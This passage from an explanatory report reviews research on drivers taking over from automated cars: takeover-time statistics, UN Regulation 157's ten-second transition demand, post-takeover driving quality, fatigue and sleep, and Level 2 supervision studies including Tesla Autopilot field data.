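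Take one with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2, purely as an illustration. The logarithms then have this spread σ and centre μ:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.2/2.7)²) ≈ 0.18, so σ ≈ 0.42

μ = ln 2.7 − σ²/2 ≈ 0.90

Five seconds is (ln 5 − μ)/σ ≈ 1.66 standard deviations above the centre on the log scale, and about 5% of drivers take longer. Seven seconds is 2.46 standard deviations above it, and 0.7% take longer. If 100,000 drivers each received one request a day, about 700 of them would take more than 7 seconds. Under an ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, only about 17 would.

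Drivers also have to take over early enough to avoid the collision. Braking to a stop from 120 km/h at 6 m/s² takes about 93 metres, which the car would cover in 2.8 seconds if it didn't slow down. A driver who relies on braking alone therefore has to start at least 2.8 seconds before the car would hit the obstacle.

| Time budget | No input before the obstacle | Too late to stop by braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
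| 5 s | 5% | 60% |
| 7 s | 0.7% | 10% |
| 10 s | 0.05% | 0.6% |

The last column is not a crash rate, since many drivers could steer into a free lane instead. But it shows why an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds is not very reassuring when the time budget is 5 seconds.

All three rows use the same curve, which is unrealistic because the spread of takeover times would change with the time budget. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, with a correlation of 0.82 between the average and the standard deviation. In Gold's experiment, the standard deviation of braking times was 0.34 seconds with the 5-second budget and 0.66 seconds with the 7-second one. Drivers who would otherwise take their time react faster under pressure, which shortens the slow end of the curve. The figures for 5 seconds are therefore probably too pessimistic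 for an alert driver who understands the danger.

Pressure can't speed up a driver who is asleep or hasn't heard the request. The experiments provide little evidence about such drivers, partly because most participants were awake and waiting for something to happen. Zhang and colleagues also point out that experiments can't record takeover times longer than the time to collision, and that the averages exclude participants who never reacted. They warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget.

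### Real cars and unexpected requests

Only 5 of the 129 studies used real cars. People may respond more slowly in a simulator because they are in no danger, or faster because a researcher is watching. Zhang and colleagues trust the direction of the effects more than the exact number of seconds.

The review by Liang and colleagues cites 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The average time was about 1.1 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis, and company averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Most of these drivers were probably trained test drivers watching the road, so their times may show little about how quickly a car owner reading the news would take over.

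Takeover requests in real cars can also arrive much later than those in experiments. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports 2025 tests of two real cars in situations beyond what their lane keeping could handle. On average, one car issued its request 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The fastest average takeover time among the 520 conditions was 0.69 seconds, so a driver of either car would have to notice the problem without help, as if there were no warning.

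Participants in experiments also know that requests are coming. Gold's participants had heard the signal in a practice drive. The 57 people in the 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues practised for ten minutes, and then each of their nine requests came after 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions. People take over about one second faster the second time than the first, and about half a second faster when they expect the request, so the published averages are probably shorter than the time an owner would take to respond to her first request in months. The short periods of automated driving are another limitation, because a driver may be less ready after an hour than after a minute.

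### The ten-second rule

Regulators had to choose a number despite these gaps. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorway-like roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally applied only up to 60 km/h but now allows speeds up to 130 km/h. Its term for a takeover request is "transition demand".

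If the driver does nothing, the car goes through these steps:

1. **At the start**, the system issues the demand and shuts off any film or other entertainment on the car's own displays. It goes on driving and may slow down, but it does not stop unless the situation requires it.
2. **Within 4 seconds**, it makes the warning more intense.
3. **After 10 seconds at the earliest**, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. It turns on the hazard lights and slows the car, normally by no more than 4 m/s².
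4. **At the end**, the car stands still, in its own lane or in a safer place such as the hard shoulder if the system is able to change lanes. It does not move off again until someone drives it.

At a steady 130 km/h, the car would cover about 360 metres in the 10 seconds and another 160 while braking, so it would stop more than half a kilometre after the first warning. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires the system to issue the demand early enough for the car to finish both the wait and the braking before it gets there. That implies a time budget of about 14 seconds, or somewhat less if the car slows down while it waits.

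When something unexpected happens, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which might be roadworks 4 seconds away. The 10 seconds is how long the system must keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over, and the rule does not guarantee the driver that much time before the hazard. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary by itself. This differs greatly from Gold's experiment, where the driver had to avoid the wreck.

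In the log-normal illustration, about 1 driver in 2,000 takes longer than the regulation's 10 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took two and a half times that limit, but had no urgent warning after 4 seconds and no braking car to prompt a response. Under the regulation, a driver who answers too late should find the car stopping. Ten seconds therefore seems a reasonable time to wait, as long as the automation can keep driving for that long. Mercedes-Benz also gives its drivers 10 seconds, as Liang and colleagues noted in their 2025 paper.

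The regulation also deals with two problems that takeover times don't capture. One is the driver who grabs the wheel without understanding the situation. During a demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the driver also steers, brakes or accelerates, or if the system confirms that she is attentive. The other is the driver who can't respond. The car has to monitor signs such as blinking and head movements, and it must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two of them have shown that she is available within the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning for up to 15 seconds before issuing the demand. If every time limit were reached, a driver could be unconscious for 55 seconds before the car began to stop, with the automation driving throughout.

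Protection is weakest when the automation breaks down. The United Nations regulation lets the system begin the stop immediately after a severe failure, such as the loss of an electronic control unit, and acknowledges that the system may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements. The driver might then have far less than 10 seconds to take over a car that can't drive safely on its own. The regulation also requires the system to recognise every situation in which it needs to hand over control, but a system that mistakes a parked lorry for open road will not issue a demand.

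The 10-second period still appears to be current. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes an amendment that dealt mainly with lane changes and passed without opposition. A larger change may come from a broader regulation on automated driving systems. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect unless enough countries object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt lane keeping systems from the older rule once they have approval under the new one. AUTOCRYPT describes the new framework as setting safety goals without prescribing particular technologies. If regulators apply that approach to takeovers, manufacturers may have to justify the number of seconds themselves.

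## How well drivers drive after taking over, and the effect of long automated drives

Drivers who respond to a takeover request in time may still drive badly afterwards. They may also do worse after an hour of automated driving than after the few minutes used in most experiments.

### Quick hands and poor driving

Drivers can get their hands on the wheel quickly and still not be ready to drive. *What determines the take-over time* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015) tested 89 people in Daimler's moving simulator, where they did a visual task while the car drove. About 26 minutes into the automated drive, the vehicle ahead swerved aside to reveal a broken-down car, with traffic blocking the next lane. If the driver did nothing, the simulated car would hit the broken-down one in 4.9 to 6.6 seconds. The researchers had grouped drivers by how they divided their glances between the road and the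 task. Those with the riskiest pattern reacted later and more often did the wrong thing, but they got their hands and feet into position as fast as everyone else.

Zeeb and colleagues tested the same idea in a 2016 paper, *Is take-over time all that matters?* The 79 drivers wrote an email, read the news or watched a video, except for a control group of 11 who had no other task. After about 11 minutes of automation, the lane markings faded in a bend and the car gave the driver 4 seconds to take over. As soon as the automation was off, a side wind pushed the car to the left for 10 seconds.

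All four groups got their hands on the wheel about equally fast. In the wind, though, drivers with no task strayed an average of 20 cm from the lane centre, compared with 28 cm for those who had been reading and 29 cm for those who had been watching the video. This effect is large by the usual statistical conventions but modest in practice, since a typical car in a motorway lane has about 80 cm to spare on each side.

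Zeeb and colleagues describe the effect on the time drivers needed to intervene as small, if there was one at all, but their figures are compatible with a larger one. Among drivers who acted before the 4 seconds ran out, those with no task took 1.86 seconds to switch off the automation and the video watchers took 3.02. The video watchers touched the wheel promptly, but more than half of them then let the time run out without intervening, compared with about a third of the control group.

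Afterwards, the drivers rated the email as the most distracting task and the video as the least. But the video watchers drove measurably worse than the control group, while the email writers did not. How distracted people feel therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well they will take over. However, the lack of an effect for email is weak evidence that email is harmless, because the researchers calculated that a comparison of the three tasks could reliably detect only differences bigger than the conventional threshold for a "large" one.

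Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, researchers at several German carmakers and suppliers, reviewed other experiments in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*. They concluded that tasks which occupy the eyes seem to affect the quality of a takeover more than its speed, but several of the experiments found no effect on either. They suggest that people may partly compensate by making a special effort when they know they have been distracted.

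Motivation can matter as much as distraction. In one experiment in the review, researchers paid drivers for every text message they finished typing and issued takeover requests when a message was nearly complete. Drivers carried on with about 70% of the messages and took over with one hand on the wheel. As a result, they kept their lane less well, on an empty road with 8 seconds' notice. Measuring only the time to the first steering input would not have shown this.

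Practice also affects speed and safety differently. Zhang and colleagues found that people take over about a second faster the second time, but they may not crash less. ONISR's *Back into the loop* (2022), a summary from the French road safety observatory, describes an experiment in which 52 people each took over twice in a simulator. Some handled the car better the second time, but the number of collisions was about the same in both sessions. Nobody crashed twice, so everyone who crashed in the second session had taken over safely in the first, which means one safe takeover is little assurance that the next will be safe.

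Ordinary driving experience may be more useful. *Highly automated driving*, a study of the abilities that predict success in a critical takeover, found that people who drove more kilometres a year were more likely to succeed. Age and years since getting a licence made no significant difference. That fits Bainbridge's argument about fading skills, but people who drive a lot may differ in other ways.

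Speed and quality are also worth separating because different things predict them. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 466 takeovers from the experiment in which 57 drivers always had a 7-second time budget. They measured quality by the minimum time to collision, the sharpest steering angle, and the hardest acceleration and braking. They also asked drivers how risky the takeover had felt, whether there had been enough time and how satisfied they were with their performance.

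They then trained a statistical model to predict each result from the driver's age, experience and driving style, and tested what other information improved the predictions. Adding how alert drivers had been and how often they had looked at the road cut the error in predicting when they would press the button for manual control by 9%. Adding their "spare capacity", meaning how capable they felt minus how demanding they found the task, made no significant difference to that prediction. Spare capacity mattered more for predicting the first deliberate steering or braking, where it cut the error by 12%, and the feeling of risk, where it cut it by 26%. Broadly, drivers tended to react faster when they were alert and to take over better when they had capacity to spare.

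The result for spare capacity needs some caution, because drivers rated their own capacity after each takeover. A driver who had just had a close call might well report that the task was hard and that she wasn't up to it. Her rating would then partly reflect the bad takeover it appears to predict.

### The first minute at the wheel

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) examined the first minute of manual driving after a takeover, although manual driving may continue for an hour. It reports results for 37 drivers, aged 28 to 67, on a simulated motorway with gentle bends, where the automation steered and controlled the car's speed, up to 70 mph. In one drive, the automation ran for six minutes at a time, then switched off for a minute of manual driving. In another, it switched off whenever an eye tracker detected that the driver had looked away from the road ahead for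 10 seconds. By the third such switch-off, about half the drivers had learned to keep the automation running by looking ahead.

After both kinds of switch-off, drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds. Their corrections then increased sharply, and the car wandered more within its lane. Both levelled off only after 35 to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and around 40 seconds to control the car adequately and steadily. At 70 mph, a car travels about 310 metres in 10 seconds and 1.25 km in 40 seconds.

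Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time in other experiments, but it measures something different. These drivers faced no imminent collision, and the researchers inferred control from the pattern of steering over time instead of timing the first input. There was little steering movement in the first 10 seconds, either because drivers weren't steering yet or possibly because they were holding the wheel still in a car that the automation had left in the middle of its lane.

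Merat and colleagues also conclude that people regain control better when they expect the switch-off. Drivers' gaze was steadier after scheduled switch-offs, but stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds after those triggered when an eye tracker detected them looking away from the road. The triggered switch-offs were therefore badly timed as well as hard to predict, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The difference in lane keeping was not statistically significant. The clearest steering difference was that drivers made more small corrections after a scheduled switch-off. The researchers interpret this as better control, although they note that such corrections normally indicate a more demanding drive. Without knowing what the road required, it is hard to say whether more corrections are good or bad.

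Later researchers have found shorter times. Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of cognitive load on drivers’ State and task performance*, objected that Merat's team had judged by eye where the curves levelled off, and proposed a statistical method instead. They tested 42 people in a simulator, with three levels of a memory task during the automated drive. The harder the task, the longer drivers took afterwards to steady the car in its lane, up to 22 seconds. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, used data from two simulator experiments and found that steering and speed settled in 8 to 10 seconds.

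| What settled | Time after the takeover | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering and speed | 8–10 s | Gruden and colleagues |
| Lane position, after a demanding memory task | Up to 22 s | Melnicuk and colleagues |
| Heart rate | 20–30 s | Melnicuk and colleagues |
| Steering corrections and lane position | 35–40 s | Merat and colleagues |

The shortest figure partly reflects how long the researchers looked. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, the last stretch of driving in the comparison began at 12 seconds, so the analysis could not have detected the kind of unsteadiness that Merat's team saw at 20 or 30 seconds. The drivers' skin conductance, a measure of stress, was still changing in those last few seconds, so they may have been driving smoothly while still under strain.

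A stabilisation time doesn't show how well someone drives once the measure has settled. A driver can keep steadily to her lane while following the lorry in front much too closely, and a driver changing lanes to avoid a wreck should not be steering steadily. These times suggest a period, somewhere between 10 and 40 seconds, when the driver would probably be less prepared than usual for a second surprise. None of the three experiments shows how much less prepared, because they measured recovery without introducing a new hazard at different points during it.

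Starting the handover earlier might shorten the unsteady period. Pampel, Large and colleagues (2018), in *Getting the driver back into the loop*, gave 16 people either 5 or 50 seconds' notice in a situation with no emergency, sometimes while they were playing an engaging tablet game. After the longer notice, people controlled their speed better and were more appropriately aware of their surroundings over the next minute of manual driving. They also did better on both measures when they had not been playing the game, but they kept their lane worse for the first 10 seconds. Having nothing to do may have made them less alert, but with 16 people the lane-keeping result could also be due to chance.

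### An hour instead of ten minutes

Owners will mostly use automated driving on long journeys, but most takeover experiments are short. Zhang and colleagues could not include the length of the automated drive in their analysis of 129 studies because so few of them reported it. The evidence on duration therefore comes from a handful of experiments designed to study it.

The clearest positive result is from Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues (2019), in *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance*. Thirty people sat in a moving simulator and watched a film of their choice while the car drove for 10 minutes, then for an hour, then for 10 minutes again. Each stretch ended with a takeover request. After the hour, drivers reacted more slowly, swerved more sharply and were drowsier than after a shorter stretch. The order of the stretches makes the result more convincing,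 because people usually improve after their first takeover, so practice should have made them better after the hour than after the first 10 minutes.

A test-track experiment is more reassuring, although the task was easier. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues had 17 people follow another car towards roadworks four times: twice while driving manually, once after a short automated drive and once after a long one. The takeover request came before the car in front changed lanes and revealed the roadworks. Every driver switched off the automation after the short drive and after the long one. That makes a large rise in outright failures unlikely, but doesn't rule out a smaller one. If 1 driver in 10 failed to respond after a long drive, a group of 17 would still contain no failures about one time in six.

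Two simulator experiments that Jarosch and colleagues summarise suggest that an hour may matter less than how the driver spends it. The researchers gave some people an engaging quiz and others a monotonous monitoring task. After 25 minutes of automated driving, the two groups took over equally well. In the second experiment the drive lasted 50 minutes, and the groups differed:

| After 50 minutes | Quiz | Monotonous monitoring |
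| --- | --- | --- |
| Eyes on the road | 0.85 s | 1.18 s |
| First braking | 1.71 s | 2.33 s |
| Drivers who hit the obstacle | 2 | 4 |

The monitoring group braked 0.62 seconds later, or about 21 metres further on at 120 km/h. About half of that delay came from looking up later, and the rest after their eyes were on the road. There were too few collisions to show a difference. The 25-minute and 50-minute results come from separate experiments, and the first may have missed a small effect, so they don't establish that takeovers start to get worse somewhere between those two durations.

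In a shorter experiment from the same review, one group did a quiz during 15 minutes of automated driving, a second had nothing to do, and a third drove manually. The quiz group stayed alert while the other two became drowsier. The groups still took over equally well, so 15 minutes apparently wasn't long enough to make them drive worse. Since the manual drivers became drowsy too, at least part of the drowsiness came from the dull road rather than the automation.

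These experiments all ended with a signal, but drivers of partially automated cars have to watch the road without one, and their attention may decline much sooner. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which the brain's electrical responses to events indicated that drivers were paying less attention after as little as 5 minutes of partial automation. The researchers attribute this to having too little to do. They distinguish it from the mental fatigue of a long drive, which set in with or without automation and was easier to detect by ordinary means, such as asking people how they felt.

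A weaker brain response does not show that a driver would miss a pedestrian, and the researchers recommend testing how people take over after different periods of automation. But if the early decline does affect driving, rules based on visible tiredness would take effect too late for safety drivers, who have to spot silent failures, because their attention could drop within minutes of setting off while they still feel awake.

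### Tired and sleeping drivers

Some people will already be tired when the car takes over. For *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues worked with UDV, the accident research arm of Germany's insurers, to study tiredness in automated cars. Their simulator experiment had four groups of 15 drivers. Two groups were short of sleep, and two had slept normally but drove for a long time. In each pair, one group used automation and the other drove manually. According to UDV, the rested drivers reached a critical situation after about an hour, regardless of how tired they were by then.

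UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers* concludes that even tired drivers cope about as well as manual drivers if the warning comes early enough. After more than 30 minutes of automated driving, 12 to 15 seconds of warning was enough for most people. Drivers who were already tired needed that much warning after only 15 minutes.

Those times are longer than the United Nations regulation's 10-second wait, and they suit only "the majority of drivers". The regulation's driver checks should detect closed eyes, but they may miss a driver who is awake and looking ahead but slow to respond.

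Someone who sleeps in a Level 4 car may still want to drive the last part of the journey. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the car wakes someone up to drive. They brought 24 volunteers to a simulator in the evening, after telling them to sleep no more than four hours the night before. Once the automation was on, the seat reclined to 45 degrees, and the volunteers had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep, on different evenings. The seat then rose, an alarm sounded, and a voice announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. The volunteers took over on a straight, empty road and drove on into a town.

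The length of the nap made little difference, but the stage of sleep just before the alarm made more. Drivers who woke from the deeper stages made more driving errors than those who were already awake, but did not take significantly longer to take over. Drivers who woke from the lightest stage were clearly slower to take over. Takeover time alone would therefore not have identified the drivers who made more errors.

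Brain and heart recordings gave a possible reason. After waking from deeper sleep, drivers showed more of the slow brain waves that go with low alertness, but their heart rate was also higher. Tomzig and colleagues suggest that the stress of having to drive raised their heart rate while their brains were still half asleep. A car that relied on heart rate alone could therefore misjudge whether a driver was awake.

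The researchers could set the length of the nap but not the stage of sleep, so people who slept deeply may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Their volunteers were also short of sleep, which tends to make waking up harder. Even so, it seems sound to conclude that a car should avoid waking people from deep sleep or give them time to recover. *Sleep and take-over in automated driving* (2020) points out that a few seconds would not even be enough to adjust the seat.

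Aviation gives an idea of how long a driver might need after waking. Under aviation guidelines, pilots should wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before going back on duty, according to Tomzig and colleagues. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer resumed his duties less than a minute after waking, and seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed. Investigators identified grogginess after sleep as the main cause. At 120 km/h, a car would travel 30 km during a 15-minute wait, and if it could drive itself safely for that long, it wouldn't need a sleeping passenger as its fallback.

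### Time, boredom or sleepiness

During a long automated drive, the driver gets bored and sleepy, and may become more absorbed in a film. Comparing a long drive with a short one therefore doesn't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of time itself. Bourrelly's team found worse takeovers after an hour, but their drivers were also drowsier, so drowsiness may explain the entire effect.

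In Jarosch's 50-minute experiment, both groups spent the same time in the car, so the difference between them must have come from their tasks. The dull task was meant to produce fatigue, so the cause could have been boredom or sleepiness. Vogelpohl's experiment tests sleepiness more directly because it included people who were tired before they set off. Those drivers needed a long warning sooner than rested ones, which should not have happened if time alone were responsible. The manual groups in Vogelpohl's experiment and in the 15-minute one help to distinguish the effect of automation from that of a monotonous road.

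Taken together, this points towards sleepiness and monotony more than the passing of time as such. It is a tentative conclusion, because it depends on comparing different simulators, tasks and emergencies. To test it properly, researchers would need to vary the length of the drive and the type of task in one experiment:

| | Engaging task | Dull task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | Neither time nor boredom | Boredom has little time to build up |
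| 60 minutes | Time without much boredom | Time and boredom together |

If time itself made people drive worse, their performance would decline from the top row to the bottom one even with an engaging task, whereas a decline caused by boredom would appear mostly in the right-hand column. The researchers would also have to measure sleepiness throughout, include a group that drove manually for the same hour, and recruit more people than any of these experiments had. By the usual calculation, they would need about 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, and Vogelpohl's groups had 15.

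An experiment with a few dozen drivers that finds no effect after 25 minutes of automated driving does not rule out moderate harm. Small experiments that do find a statistically significant effect tend to exaggerate its size.

### Breaks, quizzes and slower handovers

Bourrelly and colleagues recommend several short periods of automated driving instead of one long one. Breaks should keep drivers more alert, but each one requires another takeover. When Merat's team interrupted automated driving every six minutes, drivers needed about 40 seconds to settle each time, which was most of the minute they spent driving. Merat and colleagues did not consider regular switch-offs a very practical way to keep drivers involved. Handing over every 10 minutes on a two-hour journey would create about a dozen unsteady periods to prevent one or two worse ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much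 worse the late takeovers are, and nobody has measured both the frequent takeovers and the late ones in the same experiment.

An engaging task looks more promising for drivers who only have to answer a request. Quiz players stayed more alert in the 15-minute experiment and braked sooner in the 50-minute one. In another experiment in Jarosch's review, drivers who chose their own task took over in 2.4 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for those who were assigned the same kind of task. The risk is that drivers may not stop the task when asked, as with those who earned money for finishing their messages. Blanking the screen when the car issues the request improved reaction times and made drivers feel safer, but this only works on screens the car controls, which excludes phones and magazines.

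The Association for Psychological Science's *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that Vogelpohl and his co-authors still considered it an open question whether interesting tasks do more to keep drivers alert or to distract them from preparing to take over. The answer probably depends on the length of the drive. On a 10-minute trip there is little drowsiness to prevent, so a task mostly adds distraction. After 50 minutes, the gain in alertness may outweigh the distraction.

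None of this helps a safety driver or the driver of a partially automated car. A quiz that keeps her awake also takes her eyes off the road, and no alert will sound when she needs to look up. The monotonous task in Jarosch's experiment was more like her job than the quiz was, and after 50 minutes of it people responded more slowly even to a clear signal.

The other main proposal is to hand over more slowly. Pampel's 50 seconds' notice improved speed control and awareness, and is easy to give when the car is approaching a planned exit. Melnicuk and colleagues suggest handing over in stages. A car that detected a high mental workload in the driver could leave lane keeping or adaptive cruise control on until the workload settled, then give her full control. This would help her through the unsteady half-minute after a takeover, provided the assistance still worked. A car that hands over because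 it can no longer detect the lane markings, for example, can't offer lane keeping.

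## Driver attention and missed hazards on test tracks and public roads

Most drivers in these experiments sat in a simulator and responded to a signal, but the driver of a Level 2 car has to watch a real road and often gets no signal before a crash. Researchers have studied this task on test tracks and with cameras in people's own cars, and investigators have reconstructed crashes in which the driver missed something in plain view.

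### A garbage bag after half an hour

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the closest experimental test of unprompted supervision. In the study, 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving each supervised a car on a rural test track in Sweden. The car steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved round an object in the lane, either a filled garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car.

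The object came into full view about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, ahead. Firm braking at 6 m/s² from that speed takes about 32 metres, so a driver who only braked had to start within about a second and a half. Steering round the object was easier, since there was no other traffic. The object had also been briefly visible from a bend shortly before.

The first 30 people got a short instruction to supervise the car and no reminders. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time, and one stared at the middle of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the object appeared. In this version the car braked by itself, and only one person began steering before it braked.

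For the other 76 people, the car did not brake or give a warning, so they would hit the object unless they acted. They had more preparation. Sixteen read a two-page manual that told them to supervise continuously. Sixty had half an hour of training, including videos, that explained that the car did not detect objects on the road.

All 76 drivers also got reminders to look ahead. A researcher in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered a message after a long glance away, or after the driver had been looking mostly elsewhere for a while. If the driver kept looking away, the reminders became more insistent. Half of the trained group also had to keep their hands on the wheel. If they took their hands off, they got a message after 5 seconds and a sound after 10.

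| Preparation and reminders | Object | Drivers who hit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual, eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training, eyes | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Training, eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training, eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |
| Training, eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |

21 of the 76 people (28%) crashed. With a sample this size, the true share could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%.

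The reminders did get drivers to watch the road more. From 15 to 10 seconds before the object, drivers with reminders had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for those without. People under the hands-on-wheel rule did hold the wheel, but 9 of the 30 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who had the same training without the rule. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed video of the same 76 drives and found that the rule made no difference to when drivers began to steer. But with only 30 people in each group, the crash figures alone don't rule out that holding the wheel would prevent half of such crashes.

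### Watching the road and waiting for the car

Some drivers looked at an obstacle and still drove into it. In interviews, most of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One driver who had read the manual was about to steer but held back, expecting the car to steer round the bag.

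Victor and colleagues conclude that a driver supervising a car has to look at the road and also predict correctly what the car will do. Safety drivers have to make the same prediction when a prototype has not yet braked.

Drivers' ratings of trust fit this account. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, and those who didn't at 3.8. Pipkorn and colleagues found that only drivers with high trust crashed. But the drivers gave these ratings after the event, and those who had just hit a garbage bag may well have said they trusted the car to explain why they did nothing.

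Gaze is still relevant under this explanation, although the paper's subtitle, with its "eyes on threat", might suggest otherwise. In the last 5 seconds, 38% of the trained drivers who crashed glanced away from the road at least once, compared with 7% of those who avoided the object. In a separate analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues describe, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. Others who crashed had stared unusually steadily at the road ahead or had been slow to respond to reminders. Trust probably led some drivers to look away and others to watch without preparing to act.

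All 16 people who had read the manual felt their car drift slowly into the next lane 15 minutes before the bag appeared, yet five of them still hit the bag. Six of the 16 did nothing during the drift, and the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds. The drift may have taught drivers that the car would correct its own mistakes if they waited.

Several features of the experiment could have raised the crash rate. Participants knew that they were in a test, with staff in the car and a soft target ahead. Two of the drivers who hit the bag said they had decided not to intervene, a decision they might not have made with a real car in front of them. The experiment also had no manual-driving group, so the 28% can't all be attributed to automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator experiment that provides some of the missing comparison, reports that drivers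 made their first relevant manoeuvre later when supervising than when driving themselves, and came closer to a collision.

### The same obstacle with a warning

*It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) describes a later experiment on the same track that included takeover requests. For half an hour, 33 people rode in a car that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by a hidden driver in the back seat. The participants could read or use a phone. The car then issued a request either 9 or 18 seconds before it would reach an inflatable car, which the vehicle in front again hid until about 3 seconds before the car would reach it. Another 15 people drove with adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but leaves the steering to the driver, and got no request.

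None of the 48 drivers crashed, and those given 18 seconds' notice began braking before the obstacle came into view. In the earlier experiment, 8 of the 30 people who met the inflatable car while supervising the automation hit it, even though they, unlike these 48 drivers, had been told to watch the road. If supervising and responding to a takeover request were equally safe, a split of 8 in 30 against 0 in 33 would occur by chance less than once in 500 times. However, these were separate experiments, so other differences between them could have contributed.

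A driver who receives a takeover request learns that something needs to be done and that the car will not do it. Drivers using cruise control didn't need a request because they were already steering. Drivers supervising the automation had the least clear role, because they were responsible for a car that had handled everything so far.

Takeover requests also work on public roads, at least in undemanding conditions. In a road experiment reported in Pipkorn's thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), every driver responded to them. But for up to 15 seconds afterwards, drivers looked at the road ahead less than they did in manual driving, partly because they were looking at the instruments. No planned hazard followed the requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether drivers would have missed one.

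Adding takeover requests to a Level 2 car would not by itself solve the problem, because a system that could reliably recognise a garbage bag 9 seconds ahead could also slow down for it.

### Owners on ordinary roads

People on a test track supervise a car for half an hour, whereas owners do so for years. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have recorded owners' everyday driving with equipment in the cars and used computer vision to process the video. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) describes the method.

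In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Fridman and colleagues studied how Tesla owners used Autopilot, a Level 2 system. They reviewed 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot stopped driving, usually because the owner took over. They classed 8,682 of these as responses to a tricky situation, about one for every 9 miles driven on Autopilot. Owners used the system for about a third of their miles, and the researchers concluded that they stayed vigilant enough to supervise it.

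The analysis covers only occasions when Autopilot switched off, with or without a takeover request. Drivers would not have switched it off for a hazard they didn't notice, so the analysis could easily leave out missed hazards that did not end in a crash. It is good evidence that these owners dealt with frequent difficulties, but it can't show what share of all difficulties they noticed.

Another MIT analysis, by Morando and colleagues (2021), examined where owners looked around the time they switched Autopilot off. Before switching it off, they looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving than they did afterwards, when driving manually. The data again cover occasions when the driver chose to take over, most of them without an emergency. Owners could therefore have been less attentive with Autopilot than without it, but still attentive enough for what usually happened.

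The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has studied how drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to partial automation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 people, half of whom had a Volvo with a Level 2 system. At first these drivers behaved much as they did without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to take both hands off the wheel or show other signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, measured as a share of driving time. The trial did not test how people responded to hazards, and ten drivers per car is a small sample.

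A later IIHS study suggests that people also learn to manage the reminders. Fourteen people drove a Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, and got 3,858 warnings to pay attention, or roughly one every 3 miles. They learned the timing of the warnings and responded before they escalated, then went back to what they had been doing. These warnings were about the driver's behaviour rather than anything on the road, so they were not takeover requests.

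### Hazards in plain view

The first widely known fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A lorry turned across the road in front of a Tesla, which drove under its trailer at 74 mph without braking. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator, blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for not paying attention because he relied too much on the automation. The car had warned him several times during the trip to put his hands on the wheel, but it had not warned him about the lorry.

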